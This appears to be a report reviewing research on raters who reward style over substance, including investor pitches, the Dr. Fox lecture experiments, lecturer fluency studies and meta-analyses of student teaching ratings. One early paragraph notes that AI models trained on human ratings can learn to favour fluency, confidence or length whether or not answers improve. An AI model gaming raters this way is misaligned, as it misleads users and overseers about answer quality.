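# How people who judge human work reward style over substance

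## What rewarding style over substance means and how it is tested

People who judge work often respond to its presentation as well as its quality. Students rating lecturers, jurors weighing witnesses and employers choosing among candidates can all notice the delivery at once, but the quality may take months to show. Researchers in psychology, education and economics have tried to measure how much delivery affects such judgments and whether it makes them less accurate.

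One test compares how startup founders pitch with how their companies later perform. Accelerators, which give young companies a small standard investment, ask founders for a video of one to three minutes. In *Persuading Investors*, Hu and Ma (2025) used software to score the faces, voices and words in such videos. Founders with warm, passionate pitches were more likely to get the money, but among the companies that got it, those with warmer pitches did worse afterwards. The working version of the paper covers more than 1,000 videos sent to five American accelerators between 2010 and 2019. In that version, Hu and Ma estimate that a pitch one standard deviation (a measure of spread) warmer was associated with a three-percentage-point higher chance of funding, about 35% above the baseline.

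The question also matters for AI models, because developers train many of them to give answers that human raters score highly. If raters favor fluency, confidence or length, training can strengthen these features whether or not the answers get better.

In this report, a rater is anyone whose judgment of a performance is recorded as a score, a choice or a verdict. The performer is the person or AI model whose work the rater judges. A style cue is a feature of presentation, such as fluency, confidence or length, that can change while the quality of the work stays the same. A substance criterion is an independent measure of what the rating ought to capture, such as students' exam results for a lecturer or later growth for a startup. Validity, written r, is the correlation between ratings and the substance criterion, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Cue validity is how well a style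 cue actually predicts substance in a given setting. For example, warmth is a style cue in a startup pitch, and its cue validity depends on whether warm founders build better companies.

### A simple model of a rating

A weighted sum is enough to show how style and substance compete:

R = aQ + bS + e

Here R is the rating, Q is the quality of the work, S is its style, and e is noise, which is everything else that affects the rating, such as the rater's mood or the order of the performances. The weights a and b are how much the rating changes when quality or style, respectively, changes by one unit.

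Suppose a = 0.3 and b = 0.6. Suppose also that R, Q and S each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that quality, style and noise are independent of one another. Validity, the correlation between rating and quality, then equals a, or 0.3. Ratings and quality each explain 9% of the variance in the other (0.3² = 0.09). Style explains another 36% of the variance in ratings, and noise explains the remaining 55%.

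Few people have a feel for what a correlation of 0.3 means in practice. A more natural question is how often the higher-rated of two performers is also the better one. If ratings and quality follow a joint normal distribution and the two performers are a random pair, the probability is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

The formula has a geometric explanation. Each pair of performers is a point on a graph whose axes are the difference in quality and the part of the rating difference that is unrelated to quality, both in standard units. The point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. One line through the origin separates the pairs by which performer is better, and another separates them by which has the higher rating. The angle between the two lines is arccos(r). The higher-rated performer is the worse one only in the two wedges with this angle, which make up arccos(r)/π of the circle.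 For r = 0.3 the angle is about 72.5 degrees out of 180, so the higher-rated performer is worse in roughly 40% of pairs and better in roughly 60%.

Dunlap (1994) introduced this way of reading a correlation in *Generalizing the Common Language Effect Size Indicator to Bivariate Normal Correlations*. In his example, the heights of fathers and sons correlate at 0.40, so the taller of two fathers has the taller son 63% of the time. *CL*, a teaching note on the statistic by Wuensch (2015), lists the probability for a range of correlations. Some of those values appear here beside the share of variance explained.

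| Validity (r) | Variance explained | Higher-rated performer is the better one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.00 | 0% | 50% |
| 0.10 | 1% | 53% |
| 0.30 | 9% | 60% |
| 0.50 | 25% | 67% |
| 0.70 | 49% | 75% |
| 0.90 | 81% | 86% |

So with a validity of 0.3, the higher-rated of two performers is the better one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In the same example, ratings correlate with style at 0.6, so the higher-rated performer is the more polished one about 70% of the time.

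Averaging many independent ratings removes the noise, but it leaves the style term unchanged if all the raters share the same taste for polish. With these weights, the validity of the average rises toward a limit of 0.3/√(0.3² + 0.6²), or about 0.45, as raters are added.

### Three research designs

Researchers who want to know whether b is above zero can vary style and hold substance fixed. They give the same work to different raters, at random, in a polished and a plain version. If the average ratings differ, style caused the difference. An early example is an essay experiment by Landy and Sigall from 1974, which Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, describe. Male students gave an essay a higher rating when they believed that an attractive woman had written it than when they believed the writer was unattractive, and the gap was especially large when the essay was poor. (The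 weighted sum above leaves this out, since it assumes that style counts equally for good and bad work.)

Such an experiment does not show how valid the ratings are in ordinary use. The researchers choose how large the difference in style is, and the gap between an actor's most charming performance and a deliberately dull one may be wider than any a rater meets in a normal year. The result also depends on keeping substance fixed, which is easy for an essay with a photograph attached but much harder for a lecture, where livelier delivery may itself help students learn.

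The reverse experiment varies substance and holds style fixed. Researchers might plant errors in a report while keeping its length, tone and layout, then check whether the score falls. This measures a, the raters' sensitivity to quality. If the score barely moves, the raters missed the difference, but researchers can't tell why. Polish may have distracted the raters, or they may lack the knowledge to spot the errors in any version. The size of the planted error also matters, since anyone will miss a small enough one. Varying both style and substance in one experiment, as the essay study did, lets researchers compare the two effects directly, but only for the particular differences they chose.

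Of these designs, only correlating real ratings with an independent outcome measures validity itself, under real conditions and with real stakes. But a low correlation has many possible causes. A validity of 0.3 could come from raters who give style a weight of 0.6, or from raters who ignore style but are very inconsistent. The outcome, such as exam results or sales figures, may also be a poor measure of what the raters were trying to judge.

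Missing outcomes are another problem, because employers never see how the candidates they rejected would have done. Hu and Ma, likewise, can follow only funded companies. Even so, among those companies, warm founders did worse than cold ones, which should not happen if investors gave warmth exactly the weight it deserved. Hu and Ma think the likeliest explanation is that investors held positive pitches to a lower standard, though they do not present the link between pitch and performance as causal.

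### When a style cue deserves weight

Responding to style is not a mistake in itself, because a rater who cannot observe quality has to infer it from something, and presentation is sometimes a good guide. The standard framework for this is the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed from an idea of his colleague Fritz Heider. *Brunswik's Lens Model* (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025) describes the truth as lying on one side of a lens and the person's judgment on the other, with imperfect cues in between. A cue's correlation with the truth is its cue validity, and its correlation with the judgment is how much the person in effect uses it. The correlation between judgment and truth is the person's accuracy, or validity in the sense used here. In a 1955 application by Kenneth Hammond, ten clinical psychologists each estimated the IQ of 78 patients from four features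 of the patients' responses to inkblots. Their estimates correlated with IQ test scores at a median of 0.47.

In the rating model, validity depends heavily on the setting, even when raters behave the same way. If the weights and noise stay as they were in the worked example but style and quality correlate at 0.5, validity rises from 0.3 to about 0.55, because style now carries information about quality. If the correlation is −0.5, so that polished performers tend to do worse work, validity falls to exactly zero.

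Some style cues do help people judge accurately. Hedrih (2026), in *Intelligent people are better judges of the intelligence of others*, reports a German study in which 198 people watched one-minute videos and estimated the speakers' intelligence, which the researchers had tested. The more accurate judges relied on how clearly a speaker articulated, along with vocabulary and content. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth) pooled lens-model results from 259 task environments in 78 papers and found that judgments were fairly accurate on average, which gives no reason to assume that people generally use cues badly.

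Raters can misjudge people by using a cue to assess a quality it doesn't reflect. Gifford, Ng and Wilkinson (1985), in *Nonverbal Cues in the Employment Interview*, filmed 34 applicants for a real research assistant job and showed the films, without sound, to 18 experienced interviewers. Applicants who talked for longer described themselves as more socially skilled (a correlation of 0.50), so it was reasonable for the interviewers to give them higher marks for social skill (0.44). But the interviewers also took talking time as a sign of motivation to work (0.52), although it had almost no relation to the applicants' own reports of motivation (0.05). Overall, the interviewers' judgments correlated with the self-reports at 0.29 for social skill and 0.09 for motivation. Self-reports are a weak criterion, since applicants who want a job have reason to flatter themselves, but the mismatch between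 the cues is still clear.

Investors appear to make a similar error about warmth. In an experiment, Hu and Ma had MBA students watch ten pitches, choose investments and estimate each company's chance of success. The students expected companies with warmer pitchers to succeed more often, but they did not. Hu and Ma attribute 82% of the effect of delivery on investment to these mistaken beliefs, and 18% to a preference for positive pitches separate from the students' beliefs about the companies.

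People can adjust how much they rely on a cue if they find out how often it is right. In *Probabilistic functionalism as a limiting condition for robustness* (Forsgren, Mandl and Karreskog Rehbinder, 2025), participants chose repeatedly among three shapes with different payoffs. For 306 of them, the computer selected one option in advance, and this was the best option more often for some participants than for others. In test rounds where the preselection carried no information, people followed it in proportion to how well it had predicted the best option before. These participants had seen the payoff of every option after every choice. Someone who interviews a candidate or marks an essay seldom gets such feedback, so a habit learned in one setting can probably survive for years in another where it fails. In experiments that vary style at random, style is unrelated to quality, but raters still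 rely on it as they learned to elsewhere. They might well stop if the experiment were long and gave them feedback.

### The halo effect

Style can also affect ratings of unrelated qualities through the halo effect, in which one favourable impression spreads to ratings of other qualities. The psychologist Edward Thorndike named the effect in 1920. In the interview study, the interviewers' ratings of motivation and social skill correlated at 0.87, while the applicants' own reports of the two correlated at 0.28, or only about 0.37 after correcting for measurement error in the questionnaires.

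Nisbett and Wilson pointed out that correlations alone cannot settle the matter, because pleasant people might really be better looking on average. To test this experimentally, they filmed a Belgian psychology instructor, who spoke English with a strong French accent, in two interviews of about seven minutes. In one he was warm, welcomed discussion and spoke of students with respect. In the other he was cold, allowed little discussion and set weekly quizzes because he did not trust students to do the reading. Each of 118 students at the University of Michigan saw one version and rated how much they would like him as a teacher and how appealing they found his appearance, mannerisms and accent.

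The students liked the warm instructor far more, with a mean of 5.48 against 3.18 on an eight-point scale. Most who saw the warm version found his looks and mannerisms appealing, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. The first group split about evenly on his accent, which irritated the great majority of the second. To check that he had not smiled more in the warm version, Nisbett and Wilson showed the films without sound to another 34 students, whose ratings of his appearance and mannerisms hardly differed between the versions. The silent films could not rule out a change in his accent, so the accent result is less secure than the other two.

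The students did not notice that their liking for the instructor had affected their other ratings. Most of those the researchers asked said it had not, and those who had seen the cold version tended to report the reverse, that his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less. Raters' claims that style did not affect their judgment are therefore poor evidence. Separate scores for clarity, knowledge and organisation may also all reflect a single overall impression.

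The experiment is a limited test of style against substance. The instructor's warmth included what he said about his teaching, which a student might reasonably count as substance, and there is no correct rating of how "appealing" something is. Nisbett and Wilson showed that an impression of one trait spreads to ratings of others, but they did not measure how far it moved ratings away from an independent criterion.

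### Swayed raters, invalid ratings and exploitable raters

Writers on this subject often conflate three claims that need different evidence. One is that changing only the style of work changes its rating. Experiments that hold substance fixed can establish this.

Another claim is that ratings lack validity. Raters who are swayed by style can still give valid ratings. If the weight on quality is a = 0.8, the weight on style is b = 0.3, and quality and style are independent, polish raises scores but validity is still 0.8. To show that validity is low, researchers need an outcome to compare the ratings with, and an experiment on style does not provide one.

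The claim that performers can exploit the raters requires more: a cue that performers can change with worthwhile effort, and raters who do not discount the change. In the worked example, one standard deviation of extra polish raises a rating by 0.6 and the same improvement in quality raises it by 0.3, so a performer who finds both equally hard does better to work on polish. Performers cannot change every cue. In the study by Gifford and colleagues, older applicants reported more social skill, but applicants cannot change their age as they can change how long they talk. Once many applicants talk for longer, talking time no longer separates the skilled from the unskilled, and it no longer deserves the weight it once did. But if they all add the same amount, the ranking stays the same and the effort is wasted.

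Direct evidence of exploitation has to come from performers who change what they do, for instance because researchers coached a randomly chosen group of them or because an employer began to tie pay to ratings. The pitch videos do not provide this evidence, because they only let researchers compare founders who came across as warm with founders who did not. A cold founder who took lessons in warmth might gain less than that comparison suggests.

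## The Dr. Fox lecture and other experiments on delivery

In 1970 three American researchers, Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly, staged a lecture with an impressive speaker and almost no substance. They coached an actor, Michael Fox, to give it and introduced him to a conference of medical educators as Dr. Myron L. Fox, an authority on applying mathematics to human behaviour. According to Knight's *The Dr. Fox Effect*, they hypothesised that a sufficiently impressive lecture could leave experienced students satisfied that they had learned, even if its content was irrelevant, contradictory and meaningless. They published the results in 1973, and people who distrust student ratings of teachers have cited them ever since.

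### One actor and a meaningless lecture

The actor knew nothing about his subject, game theory in the education of doctors. He got his material, a five-page magazine article for lay readers, only the day before the lecture, according to Improbable Research's *The Legendary Dr Fox Lecture* (2011). He and the researchers turned it into an hour of vague references, contradictions, repetition and unrelated jokes. Carpenter, Mickes and colleagues report in *The Effect of Instructor Fluency on Students' Perceptions of Instructors* that over 90% of the audience found the lecture interesting, well organised and thought-provoking, with good examples. They add that nobody mentioned the contradictions in their written comments, and nobody said they had suspected a hoax when the researchers revealed it.

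That live audience had only 11 members, so "over 90%" means that at most one person disagreed on any of these questions. Two more groups, of 11 mental health educators and 33 educators and administrators on a graduate course, also rated the lecture favourably. Strømsø (2016), in *Forførende entusiasme*, a Norwegian review of the research, explains that the actor spoke once and that these two groups watched a film. Some accounts, including Armstrong (1980), say instead that he spoke three times.

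*Footage of the Michael Fox lecture*, an online discussion of the study, lists most of the questionnaire's eight items, including whether the speaker seemed interested in his subject, used enough examples, organised his material well and presented it in an interesting way. An honest listener could say yes to several of these after an hour of lively nonsense. None of the listed items is about whether the listener understood the lecture. One person commented that it was "too intellectual a presentation", which may have been a polite way of saying they hadn't followed it.

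The study therefore supports only the conclusion that a charming speaker can get good marks on a typical questionnaire for a talk without content. It had no control group, such as an audience that heard the same script read dully or a substantive lecture by the same man, so we can't tell how much his charm raised the ratings. Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly wrote that satisfied students might have little more than an illusion of having learned, but they neither tested the audience's learning nor asked anyone how much they had learned.

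The 1973 study had only one lecturer and no examination, but popular versions often describe a different experiment. In Futility Closet's *The Dr. Fox Effect* (2019), for example, the actor competes with a real scientist, both men lecture first in a monotone and then engagingly, and the audiences take an examination. This version seems to mix the 1973 study with a later one, which varied the delivery and tested the students but used the same actor throughout.

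### Six versions of one lecture

For the later experiment, reported in *An Experimental Study of the "Doctor Fox Effect"* (1974), Ware and Reed Williams wrote six word-for-word scripts on the biochemistry of memory. Two scripts contained 26 substantive points, two contained 14 and two contained only 4. To fill the time in the thinner scripts, they added details of experiments without their results, unrelated examples, short stories and announcements of what the lecture would cover. The actor who had played Dr. Fox delivered one script at each level expressively, with enthusiasm, humour and warmth, and the other flatly.

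The analysis covers 207 students at Southern Illinois University. Each watched one videotape, filled in an 18-item questionnaire about the lecture and took a 26-question multiple-choice test. The table shows the average scores, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Delivery | Teaching points | Satisfaction | Test score (of 26) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expressive | 26 | 58.0 (13.9) | 12.5 (5.3) |
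| Expressive | 14 | 59.1 (15.2) | 10.9 (3.4) |
| Expressive | 4 | 53.9 (13.7) | 9.5 (2.7) |
| Flat | 26 | 48.7 (15.2) | 9.5 (3.9) |
| Flat | 14 | 35.5 (11.5) | 7.7 (2.6) |
| Flat | 4 | 34.4 (11.5) | 8.4 (2.2) |

When the actor spoke flatly, students rated their satisfaction with the full lecture 14.3 points higher than with the thinnest one, a difference of about one standard deviation. When he spoke expressively, the gap was only 4.1 points, which could easily be chance. The lively delivery reduced the effect of content on the ratings, which statisticians call an interaction. Students even gave the expressive lecture that covered 4 points of content a slightly higher average rating than the flat one that covered 26, though the difference was not statistically significant.

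However, students who saw an expressive lecture also did better on the test, by an average of 2.4 questions, and this gain appeared at all three levels of content. Delivery explained more of the variance in test scores than content did. Across the six lectures, average satisfaction and average test score correlate at about 0.87, so someone who used these ratings to pick lectures would have done fairly well. The ratings were a poor guide only among the three expressive lectures, where test scores ran from 9.5 to 12.5 and satisfaction barely changed.

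That correlation is weak evidence about teaching in general, because it comes from only six lectures and Ware and Williams chose the extremes. But it does undermine the usual interpretation of the experiment, that students reward empty charm. If lively delivery helps students learn, it is part of a lecture's quality, and students are right to give it some credit, though these students probably gave it too much. Expressive delivery raised satisfaction by about 1.3 standard deviations and test scores by about 0.7, while covering 26 points instead of 4 raised both by roughly 0.6 or 0.7.

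It is also unclear whether the higher scores came from learning. The test covered all 26 points, yet students who heard 4 of them from the expressive lecturer scored the same as students who heard all 26 from the flat one. Perhaps the flat lecture taught almost nothing. Ware and Williams suggested instead that a lively lecture makes students try harder on the test afterwards. Another weakness is that they split three existing classes in two at random and gave each of the six groups one tape, so some differences in results between tapes may come from differences between classes. The groups were, however, similar in grades, prior interest and five other respects.

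Expressive delivery could plausibly improve learning. Students learn little from a lecture they have stopped following, and Struthers and Perry (1993) argue that lecturers who use their voice, hands and posture are more likely to get and keep students' attention. But some ways of being entertaining reduce learning. Strømsø describes a 2005 experiment by Harp and Maslich in which students remembered and understood less of a lecture's explanation of lightning when they also heard interesting but irrelevant facts, such as the danger to swimmers and golfers. The expressive style in the Dr. Fox tapes mixed gestures and enthusiasm with humour, so it may have both helped and hindered learning. Among later experiments with expressive lecturers, Carpenter and colleagues list three that found no significant gain in test scores and a few that did.

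### What happens when students have a reason to learn

Students who watch a taped lecture for an experiment have little reason to care about the biochemistry of memory, so in 1976 Williams and Ware paid students for correct answers on the test. Half knew about the money before the lecture, and the others were told only after rating it. Strømsø reports that delivery no longer affected test scores, but the expressive lecturer still got good ratings whatever the content.

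These ratings were totals over the whole questionnaire, so they could rise with delivery even if no student made a mistake. A student who says that a lively lecturer was enthusiastic is right, and that answer raises the total.

Marsh and Ware (1981), in *Effects of expressiveness, content coverage, and incentive on multidimensional student rating scales*, reanalyzed data from two of the experiments and divided the rating questions into five groups, including enthusiasm and knowledge. In the incentive condition most like a classroom, expressive delivery raised only the ratings of enthusiasm, while content raised both the ratings of the lecturer's knowledge and the students' test scores. For these students the Dr. Fox effect had largely disappeared. Among students with no incentive to learn, delivery influenced all five groups of ratings, as well as test scores, more than content did. That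 pattern looks like a halo effect. The reanalysis narrowed a finding that Ware had helped to publish in 1973.

Other experiments in Strømsø's review suggest that incentives are not enough to remove the Dr. Fox effect. Perry, Abrami and Leventhal (1979) replaced the actor with a real professor, chose a topic from the students' own field and gave them a week with reading material before a second test. They promised half the students extra course credit for doing well on that test. They concluded that the effect appeared in only one of the four groups, the students who had been promised credit and had not studied the reading.

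Using separate rating scales does not reliably prevent delivery from influencing the scores either. Meier and Feldhusen (1979) used separate scales with a modified version of the Dr. Fox tapes. Expressive delivery raised the scores on every scale, while content affected only the ratings of how well the lecturer explained things. They also told some students that the ratings would count towards the lecturer's promotion and others that he would use them to improve, but this made no difference to the ratings.

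Abrami, Leventhal and Perry combined 12 versions of the experiment in a 1982 review. They found that, on average, expressiveness had a substantial effect on ratings and a much smaller one on learning, while content had a substantial effect on learning and a much smaller one on ratings. They cautioned that few real lecturers are as lively or as dull as the actor was told to be, so delivery would distort ratings less in ordinary teaching.

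### Whether the audience felt it had learned

Forty years after the original study, Eyal Peer and Elisha Babad found the film of the lecture and showed it to students, with the original questionnaire. *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited* (2014) reports that students in every sample again rated the lecture highly. According to Kurtz (2014), in *Reevaluating 'Dr. Fox Effect,' Study Finds Students Can Spot a Nonsensical Lesson*, the ratings stayed high when Peer and Babad replaced yes-or-no answers with six-point scales, removed the introduction that presented Fox as a world expert, reworded positive questions as negative ones, and showed the film to graduate students who had studied game theory.

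In some versions of the study, researchers warned students beforehand that people tend to agree with any statement on a questionnaire, and asked them to answer according to their true feelings instead. The ratings stayed high, but a student who enjoyed the lecture could follow that advice and still rate it highly. Nobody in the study warned students that good delivery might hide poor content. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether such a warning would work, though writers sometimes cite it to show that people cannot resist a charming speaker even when forewarned.

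Peer and Babad's most important addition was to ask the students directly whether they had learned anything. Most said they had not. In conversations with the researchers, students who knew game theory called the content meaningless but still found Fox engaging and entertaining. Peer and Babad concluded that this "ruled out" the idea that the lecture had seduced people into believing they had learned. The high ratings mostly reflected enjoyment, which the questionnaire could not distinguish from learning.

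"Ruled out" is too strong, though. Kurtz writes that almost all the students denied having learned, but Strømsø looked at the results in detail and found that about 30% felt they had learned something, which is still worrying for a lecture without content. FORRT's *The Doctor Fox Lecture*, an entry in a replication database, records the outcome as "mixed", which seems fair.

The film had been hard to get for decades, and most people who wrote about the study had never seen it. Kurtz reports that Mikhail Simkin, who studies citations, wrote to 70 authors who had cited the 1973 paper. Of the 48 who replied, five had watched the film. Babad had also cited the paper without seeing the film, and he said that watching it changed his opinion of the research and led to the replication.

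### Fluent and halting lecturers

Other experiments suggest that good delivery makes students overestimate their learning. In 2013 Carpenter, Wilford, Kornell and Mullaney filmed an instructor giving the same one-minute scientific explanation twice. In one version she faced the camera and spoke smoothly without notes. In the other she hunched over a desk, read from notes, stumbled and paused awkwardly. Students rated the instructor 4.2 out of 5 in the fluent version and 1.5 in the halting one, but the two groups remembered about the same amount. Those who saw the halting version predicted their memory scores fairly accurately, while those who saw the fluent one expected to recall about twice as much as they did.

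The usual explanation is processing fluency, which is how easy something feels to read, hear or understand. Students notice that an explanation was easy to follow and conclude that it will be easy to remember.

Hardly anyone has time to get bored in a one-minute lecture, so Carpenter and colleagues repeated the comparison with a 22-minute lesson on signal detection theory, the study of how people tell signals from noise. Students watched animated slides while an off-screen instructor spoke either confidently or with stumbles and frequent "ums". They predicted their score on a 20-question test, then took it immediately in one experiment, after ten minutes in another and after a day in the last.

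| Delay before test | Fluent: predicted | Fluent: actual | Halting: predicted | Halting: actual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 62% | 66% | 62% | 65% |
| 10 minutes | 44% | 56% | 48% | 62% |
| 1 day | 63% | 60% | 57% | 52% |

In all three experiments, students again rated the fluent instructor higher for organisation, preparation, knowledge and effectiveness, but their predicted test scores did not differ significantly between the two versions. So these students could think much better of the instructor without thinking that they had learned more from her. In the first two experiments, both groups did better than they had predicted. Only the one-day test showed a reliable difference in learning, in favour of the fluent instructor.

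In the last experiment, Carpenter and colleagues also asked the students what they had based their predictions on. Many cited the difficulty of the material or their own ability to learn. The 12 students in the fluent group who relied strongly on the instructor were clearly overconfident, while the 21 such students in the halting group were not. This evidence is weak because the subgroups are small, the students chose their own basis for judgment, and the difference only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.046). Across the whole fluent group, students who relied more on the instructor also tended to be more overconfident, with a correlation of 0.34.

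The result would explain why a one-minute film of a woman talking misled students when a voice over slides did not. In the film, the instructor was nearly the only thing to judge by. The result also fits *Instructor fluency leads to higher confidence in learning, but not better learning* (Toftness, Carpenter and colleagues, 2018), which used a 31-minute lecture. The instructor either moved around and gestured or hunched over a podium and read in a monotone. Students thought they had learned more from the livelier version, but they scored no better on tests immediately afterwards or a day later. So a longer lecture does not remove the illusion if the instructor's behaviour is conspicuous enough.

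*Effects of lecture fluency and instructor experience on students' judgments of learning* (2020) found the same illusion in two further experiments. Telling students beforehand that the instructor was experienced or inexperienced had no significant effect. After the fluent lecture, students were more interested in the material and more willing to attend the class. If fluent lecturers keep students coming for a whole term, they may improve learning in a way that a test after a single lecture cannot detect.

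In at least one replication, students' extra confidence had some basis. *Lecturer fluency can impact students' judgments of learning and actual learning performance* (Wilford, Kurpad and colleagues, 2020) reports three experiments, in each of which students watched two videos and tried to recall the content of each. Fluent delivery generally raised students' predictions of how much they would recall, as it had in the 2013 study, which Wilford co-wrote, but this time it also improved their recall. The effect of fluency on ratings of the instructor is therefore much more consistent than its effect on learning.

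These findings can be reconciled with Peer and Babad's because students answered different questions in the two kinds of experiment. Dr. Fox's listeners had to say whether they had learned anything from a lecture with no content. They could check by looking for one idea to take away, and most found none. The lectures in the fluency experiments had real content, and students had to estimate how much of it they would remember. They had all learned something, so they had no such simple check, and the ease of listening could raise their estimates. Students who can recognise an empty lecture can therefore still misjudge how much they will remember from one with real content. This is an error of calibration, the match between how confident people are and how often they are right.

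The comparisons differ as well. Peer and Babad used the same lively film throughout, so they measured how many students felt they had learned, but not how much the delivery added to that feeling. An experiment with both versions could show how many students would have felt the same after a dull reading of the script.

Students in real classes can also underestimate how much they learn. In a randomised study of a physics course by Deslauriers and colleagues (2019), half the students had a traditional lecture while the others had an active class, and they swapped for the next topic, as the researchers explain in TheScienceBreaker. The University of Maine at Presque Isle's *Did I actually learn something* reports that students learned more in the active classes but felt they had learned less. The researchers attribute this to students mistaking the extra effort of active classes for poor learning.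 The study changed the whole method of teaching, so it doesn't test delivery alone, but here too students judged their learning by how smoothly the class went.

### Silent clips of teachers

If delivery strongly influences ratings, people should be able to predict a teacher's ratings from delivery alone. Ambady and Rosenthal tested this in *Half a Minute* (1993). They took three silent ten-second clips of each of 13 university teachers and asked nine strangers to rate the teachers on traits such as warmth, confidence and enthusiasm. The combined ratings correlated at 0.76 with the ratings that the teachers' own students gave at the end of term. In a second study, with 13 high school teachers, the correlation with the principal's ratings was 0.68. Predictions from five-second and even two-second clips were not significantly less accurate.

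The criterion in both studies was another set of ratings. Ambady and Rosenthal did not measure what anyone had learned, so 0.76 is not a validity in the sense used here. It shows that strangers and students agree, though readers often take it to mean that people can recognise a good teacher in seconds. The agreement is equally consistent with two explanations. Perhaps good teachers move differently, and both groups noticed. Or perhaps the students spent a term responding to the same gestures that the strangers saw in 30 seconds, and would have rated a charming but useless teacher just as highly.

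The correlation of 0.76 is also imprecise, because with only 13 teachers its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.36 to 0.92. It is based on the average of nine strangers' ratings, and a single stranger's ratings would probably have correlated less strongly.

### Silent videos of musicians

*Sight over Sound in the Judgment of Music Performance* (Tsay, 2013) tested how much appearance matters when people judge music, where the substance is sound. Participants were given short clips of the three finalists in each of ten international classical competitions and asked to pick the actual winner. Some only heard the clips, some only saw them, and others did both. Guessing would be right a third of the time. People who watched silent video chose correctly about half the time, but those who only heard the clips did no better than chance, and adding sound to the video removed the advantage.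 The pattern was the same for professional musicians and novices. Most participants had said that sound mattered most to their judgment. The students in Nisbett and Wilson's study similarly denied that liking the instructor had affected their other ratings.

Tsay concluded that people, including expert judges, rely mainly on what they see. Mehr, Scannell and Winner re-examined this in their 2018 paper, *Sight-over-sound judgments of music performances are replicable effects with limited interpretability*. They accepted that the effect can be replicated but objected to what people conclude from it.

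Such caution is reasonable, partly because the finalists in an international competition have all survived several rounds of selection by sound. They probably sound much alike, especially in a few seconds. A listener who cannot tell three excellent pianists apart in that time might easily tell an excellent one from a mediocre one. The participants also had to guess the jury's decision rather than say who played best, and the jury had watched the performances as well as heard them. If showmanship swayed the jurors, silent video would help people predict the winner without giving them any information about the music. But a pianist's movements may also reflect real control and expression, in which case the viewers were using a cue that deserved some weight.

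To separate these explanations, researchers would need a measure of musical quality that does not depend on sight, such as the verdict of experts who hear the full performances from behind a screen. If silent clips predicted the competition result but not the experts' verdict, that would be good evidence that the original juries had rewarded appearance.

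## Student ratings of teachers compared with what students learn

Silent clips of teachers predicted the ratings their students gave them, but the researchers did not measure what the students had learned. Nearly every university in North America asks students to rate their teachers on a questionnaire called a student evaluation of teaching (SET), and many use the results in decisions about hiring, promotion and pay. Students usually fill it in during the last weeks of a course, before they get their final grades. The main argument for using SETs in these decisions is that students learn more from the teachers they rate highly.

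### One course, many sections, one exam

The standard way to compare ratings with learning is a multisection study. A large course, such as introductory psychology, is split into sections, each with its own teacher but all with the same syllabus and final exam. Students rate their teacher before they take the exam. Researchers then correlate the sections' average ratings with their average exam scores. If students learn more from highly rated teachers, sections with higher ratings should also have higher scores.

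Ratings and learning have to be compared between sections of a course. Within a section, students who are doing well may like the teacher more, but they all have the same teacher, so differences in their ratings can't show which teachers are better. The sample is therefore much smaller than it looks, since a course with 1,000 students in ten sections gives only ten data points.

Ideally, universities would assign students to sections at random, but they rarely do. Strong students may seek out a popular teacher, who then has both high ratings and high exam scores without having taught students more than other teachers did. Some researchers adjust for this by predicting each student's exam score from earlier grades or tests, then averaging the differences between actual and predicted scores in each section.

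### How the correlation shrank

In 1981 Peter Cohen combined 68 multisection studies, which compare sections of the same course taught by different teachers. He found an average correlation of 0.43 between teachers' ratings and their sections' exam averages. At that correlation, the higher-rated of two sections would have the better exam average about 64% of the time. Cohen wrote that students do "a pretty good job of distinguishing among teachers", and defenders of student ratings have cited his review ever since.

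Uttl, White and Gonzalez (2017), in *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness*, reexamined Cohen's data. They found that he had weighted every study equally, although some had only five sections and more than a third had ten or fewer. Correlations from so few sections vary widely by chance. In one study of eight calculus sections, the correlation was 0.91, which is hard to believe because both ratings and exam averages depend on much besides the teacher.

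Small studies also need large correlations to reach statistical significance. The correlation has to exceed about 0.88 with five sections, 0.63 with ten, and 0.20 with 100. Suppose the true correlation is 0.2 and many researchers each study ten sections. Only those who happen to get a correlation above 0.63 will have a significant positive finding. If journals prefer significant findings, the published average will be well above 0.2, even if every researcher was honest and careful.

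Cohen's reviewers had raised this concern, but he replied that the number of sections had little effect on the correlations. Uttl and colleagues plotted the correlations against study size and found that they were smaller in larger studies. In the four largest studies they collected, with 190, 119, 85 and 82 sections, the correlations were 0.04, −0.26, −0.09 and 0.21.

In a 2009 review, Dennis Clayson found an average correlation of 0.33 between ratings and learning when he counted every study equally, but only 0.13 when he weighted studies by their number of sections. The second figure is unreliable because he treated what remained of Cohen's review as a single study with 35 sections. It was actually 35 studies with hundreds of sections in total, so their higher correlations got too little weight.

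Uttl and colleagues then did their own search and found 97 multisection studies. The table shows their main estimates beside the earlier ones.

| Studies | How the average was calculated | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cohen's review | All studies count equally | 0.43 |
| Cohen's data, reanalysed | Corrected for small-study bias | 0.27 |
| Clayson's review | All studies count equally | 0.33 |
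| Clayson's review | Weighted by number of sections | 0.13 |
| All 97 studies | Larger studies count for more | 0.23 |
| All 97 studies | Corrected for small-study bias | 0.12 |
| 34 studies that control for ability | Larger studies count for more | 0.16 |
| 34 studies that control for ability | Corrected for small-study bias | −0.06 |

The correction fits a line relating each study's correlation between ratings and learning to the study's precision, then extends the line to an imaginary study of infinite size. Controlling for students' ability alone leaves a correlation of 0.16, or 0.20 without two small studies that reported extreme negative correlations. Applying the correction as well lowers the estimate to about zero, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.17 to 0.07.

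Uttl and colleagues concluded that students do not learn more from professors with higher ratings. They showed convincingly that a correlation of 0.43 is too high, but their evidence that the true correlation is zero is weaker. Their correction assumes that small studies differ from large ones only because of bias, though they may also cover different kinds of courses and teachers. Nearly 40% of the sections in the 34 studies come from a single report on economics courses, so the result for large studies depends heavily on that report. If the true correlation were zero, an average of 0.43 would require journals to favour positive results over negative ones, as well as significant results over insignificant ones. Yet journals published the two extreme negative results, −0.94 from eight sections and −0.75 from twelve.

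### The case for student ratings

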